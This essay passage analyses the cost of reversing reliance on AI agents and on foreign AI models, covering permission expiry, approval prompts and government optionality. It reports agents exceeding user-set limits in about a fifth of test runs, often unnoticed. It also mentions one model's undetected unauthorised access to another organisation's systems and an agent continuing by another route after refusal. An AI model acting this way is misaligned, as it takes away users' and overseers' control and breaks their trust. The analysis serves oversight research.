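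Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents cross limits that users set in words. They expanded 44 documented cases of agents overstepping into 286 tasks, each specifying what the user asked for, what counts as finishing, and which actions the user did not authorise. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent might overstep by posting the user's code there.

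The researchers did 6,864 runs, using four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three kinds of agent software. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to exceed their authority in 23.5% of runs, compared with 17.6% for malicious instructions.

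The result is good evidence that a limit written into the instructions is unreliable. It doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in daily use, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around known temptations. They also deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, so the result doesn't measure what happens when software enforces the limit.

It also suggests why users may not notice when an agent oversteps. Agents completed the task in about 92% of the runs in which they overstepped, so the user would have received the expected result. More serious incidents can also stay hidden. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) mentions a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems and nobody detected it for months.

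Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference may partly reflect which tasks led agents to ask. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised action that an agent proposed and never got tired, so a person who approves by habit would provide less protection.

Refusing one request may not stop an agent. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, but the agent continued another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

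### Dependence raises the reversal cost

A firm can notice a flaw in an agent and still not use a working off-switch, because it can no longer manage without the agent. Suppose that revoking the permission costs the wholesaler 50 at first, and that this cost grows by half each period as buyers leave and suppliers connect their systems to the agent. After four periods it is about 253. A firm that looks only one period ahead would pay the cost only if it were below 250, so it would leave the agent running even if a flaw appeared then.

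American politicians worry about the same process on a national scale. A joint report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party examines US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models and compares the models with telecom equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

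*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report as warning that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen's foreword applies those figures to foreign technology in general, with Huawei and ZTE as its main example. For AI models, it estimates that replacement "can take months of work". That estimate is more plausible for a single company, which can often switch models without removing any physical equipment. Finding every copy may take much longer, because developers adapt and rename models and build them into other products.

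The chairmen want American companies to use American models, so they have a reason to stress the danger. But their argument about dependence applies to any supplier. The price that attracts a customer may not last, and some Chinese developers' new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. So a firm that calculates its reversal cost when it adopts a model will underestimate what it would have to pay later.

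### Leaving the choice to somebody else

An option never has negative value to a person who will make the later choice well, because that person can ignore it. But it can have negative value if somebody else will choose. Suppose the agent is only 50% likely to be reliable, so one period of use has an expected value of −75. The wholesaler's manager could permanently rule out the permission, which is worth 0, or leave the decision to a successor who will know whether the agent is reliable.

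Keeping the choice open is worth 50 if the successor uses that knowledge. If the successor grants the permission regardless, perhaps because their bonus depends on the number of orders, keeping it open is worth −75. It is therefore better than refusing for good only if the chance that the successor uses the knowledge is above 60%.

The main philosophical objection to keeping choices open for future decision-makers is that it helps only if they are well informed and well motivated. There are reasons to doubt both in the case of AI. If agents do most of the purchasing, fewer people will know enough about purchasing to judge the agents. Governments may also come to depend on the companies they would have to restrain.

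One reply is that today's decision-makers also have bad incentives, and know less than their successors will. Closing off a choice makes sense only for someone with good reason to trust their own judgement over their successor's. The worry about successors' incentives is strongest when the option left open is a dangerous power. A manager with bad motives can do little harm by switching off a purchasing agent, but the ability to take over every AI developer would let a badly motivated government do a great deal.

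### Making an undo more likely to happen

The easiest way to keep people from approving requests out of habit is to ask them less often and at better moments. Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting. Although many of those rejections probably concern taste, not danger, they show that people do read plans. However, an agent can depart from an approved plan, as OpenClaw departed from its instructions.

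Anthropic's solution is to let software answer most of the prompts. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans run by default in "auto mode", where a classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or outside the user's own environment. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. Having the testers review every command as well would have raised that only to 89.6%, because they refused just six commands that the classifier allowed. For the wholesaler, such a classifier would be better than the habituated manager unless it wrongly blocked a reliable agent about half the time.

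Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is sensible only if they see few other prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether an action is recoverable, so that a busy reviewer would know which actions to check more carefully.

Permissions that expire unless somebody renews them deal with neglect. Markus Nispel, an executive at the network company Extreme Networks, recommends time-limited access and a clear way to revoke it in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*. Expiry changes what happens when nobody is paying attention. Let s be the chance that the wholesaler reviews the agent at the end of the first period and acts correctly on what it finds. With a free undo, the permission is worth

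- 60 + 50s if it continues by default
- 30 + 80s if it expires by default.

With these figures, expiry is never better for the same s, because an unreviewed agent still earns an expected 30 in the second period. Expiry can be better if the deadline makes a review more likely. If the firm would otherwise review the agent 40% of the time, expiry is worthwhile once it raises this above 62.5%. Expiry is also the better default if a flawed agent would now lose more than 400 a period, for example because it places larger orders than when the firm granted the permission.

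Expiry therefore suits permissions that could let an agent do great damage, or that cover an agent whose model has changed. For minor permissions it mostly creates more prompts, and people can renew out of habit too. Users are instead moving toward standing permissions. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code.

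Rehearsing work without the agent improves the firm's ability to withdraw it and limits dependence on it. Recovery drills test whether a firm can restore its data, but the wholesaler also needs to know whether it can buy stock without the agent. Suppose a period is a year of 250 working days and the firm switches the agent off for four of them. This forgoes at most 4/250 of the 100 that a reliable agent earns, or 1.6. Each percentage point added to u is worth 0.5, so the rehearsals are worthwhile if they make the firm at least 3.2 percentage points more likely to withdraw a flawed agent. They also give the remaining buyers practice, which slows the growth of the reversal cost.

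### Radical optionality

Governments face the same problem with laws. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate competently later. They assume that AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody can predict its form, and that some government oversight will eventually be necessary. Hiring experts and setting up secure testing take years, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will start preparing too late.

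Their proposals include reports from developers, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security for model weights and higher pay for technical staff. They would also keep definitions easy to update. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model.

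This is a good answer to the worry that future decision-makers will be badly informed, and it gives them more ways to act, but it does less to address their motivation. Winter and Bullock accept that governments could use new powers to entrench themselves or punish opponents. They therefore leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals and suggest requiring officials to use AI systems that refuse illegal orders. The drawback is that a government would want emergency powers if a dangerous system were already spreading.

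Having the power to undo a decision also doesn't guarantee that people will use it. A reader responding to Bullock's summary of the proposal in AI Frontiers objected that keeping options open relies on somebody knowing when to use them, whereas many small automated decisions may do harm without there ever being an obvious moment to step in. Another doubted that the United States could build an expert regulator whose members the president can fire at will. Winter and Bullock mention one partial remedy, "if-then" rules that take effect when a specified event occurs. These let people decide what to do before dependence has grown, although somebody still has to detect the event and enforce the rule.

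Winter and Bullock go too far when they claim that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital." They argue that, given the stakes, even a 5% chance of helping would justify a measure many times over. But a small chance of a small improvement may be worth very little, and the measure would take up the time of experts who, as they stress, are scarce. Like any other option, a capacity is worth less if a government is unlikely to use it.

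### Measuring the discount

A firm could estimate u by planting harmless faults in its agents' work and recording whether anybody noticed, how long that took, whether the order to stop worked, how much the agent did in the meantime, and whether the managers then withdrew the permission. Suppose staff notice 60 of 100 planted faults, stop the agent in 54 of those cases and withdraw the permission in 43. Then u is 0.43, and an early grant with a free undo is worth 81.5 instead of 110, only 1.5 more than waiting. With 100 trials, the 95% margin of error on u is about 0.10 either way, so the firm couldn't be sure that the undo justifies starting early.

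The same test may also lower the value of waiting. Waiting is worth 80 only if the firm is sure to see the news about flawed agents elsewhere. If it misses 40% of those warnings too, and grants the permission whenever it has seen none, waiting is worth 30 + 50 × 0.6 = 60. Inattention is therefore not in itself a reason to wait. An off-switch that fails, or managers who won't use it, would lower only the value of granting the permission early.

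Planted faults would not show whether managers are willing to withdraw an agent's permission, because managers who know that a fault is harmless have no reason to keep a valuable agent running in spite of it. To measure willingness, the firm needs to record what withdrawing the permission would have cost on the day somebody confirmed a real fault, and whether the firm withdrew it. The firm should also update its estimate of the reversal cost at every renewal.

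Researchers could compare ways of asking for approval by adapting the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). All participants supervise the same 18 actions over a simulated day, and the groups differ only in which actions need approval, run automatically or are blocked. A longer version, with dangerous actions placed at random, would show how quickly attention fades under each set of rules. Researchers should also count refusals of safe actions, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every dangerous one.

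Governments have far fewer cases to learn from. The best available measure is probably the delay between an official warning and effective action, and the House report provides two examples. Congress did not pay to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment until years after the 2012 warning. The federal government restricted new foreign-made drones only in December 2025, when police forces, farmers and power companies already relied on drones from the Chinese company DJI. A government that expects to respond faster to AI should be able to explain what has changed since.
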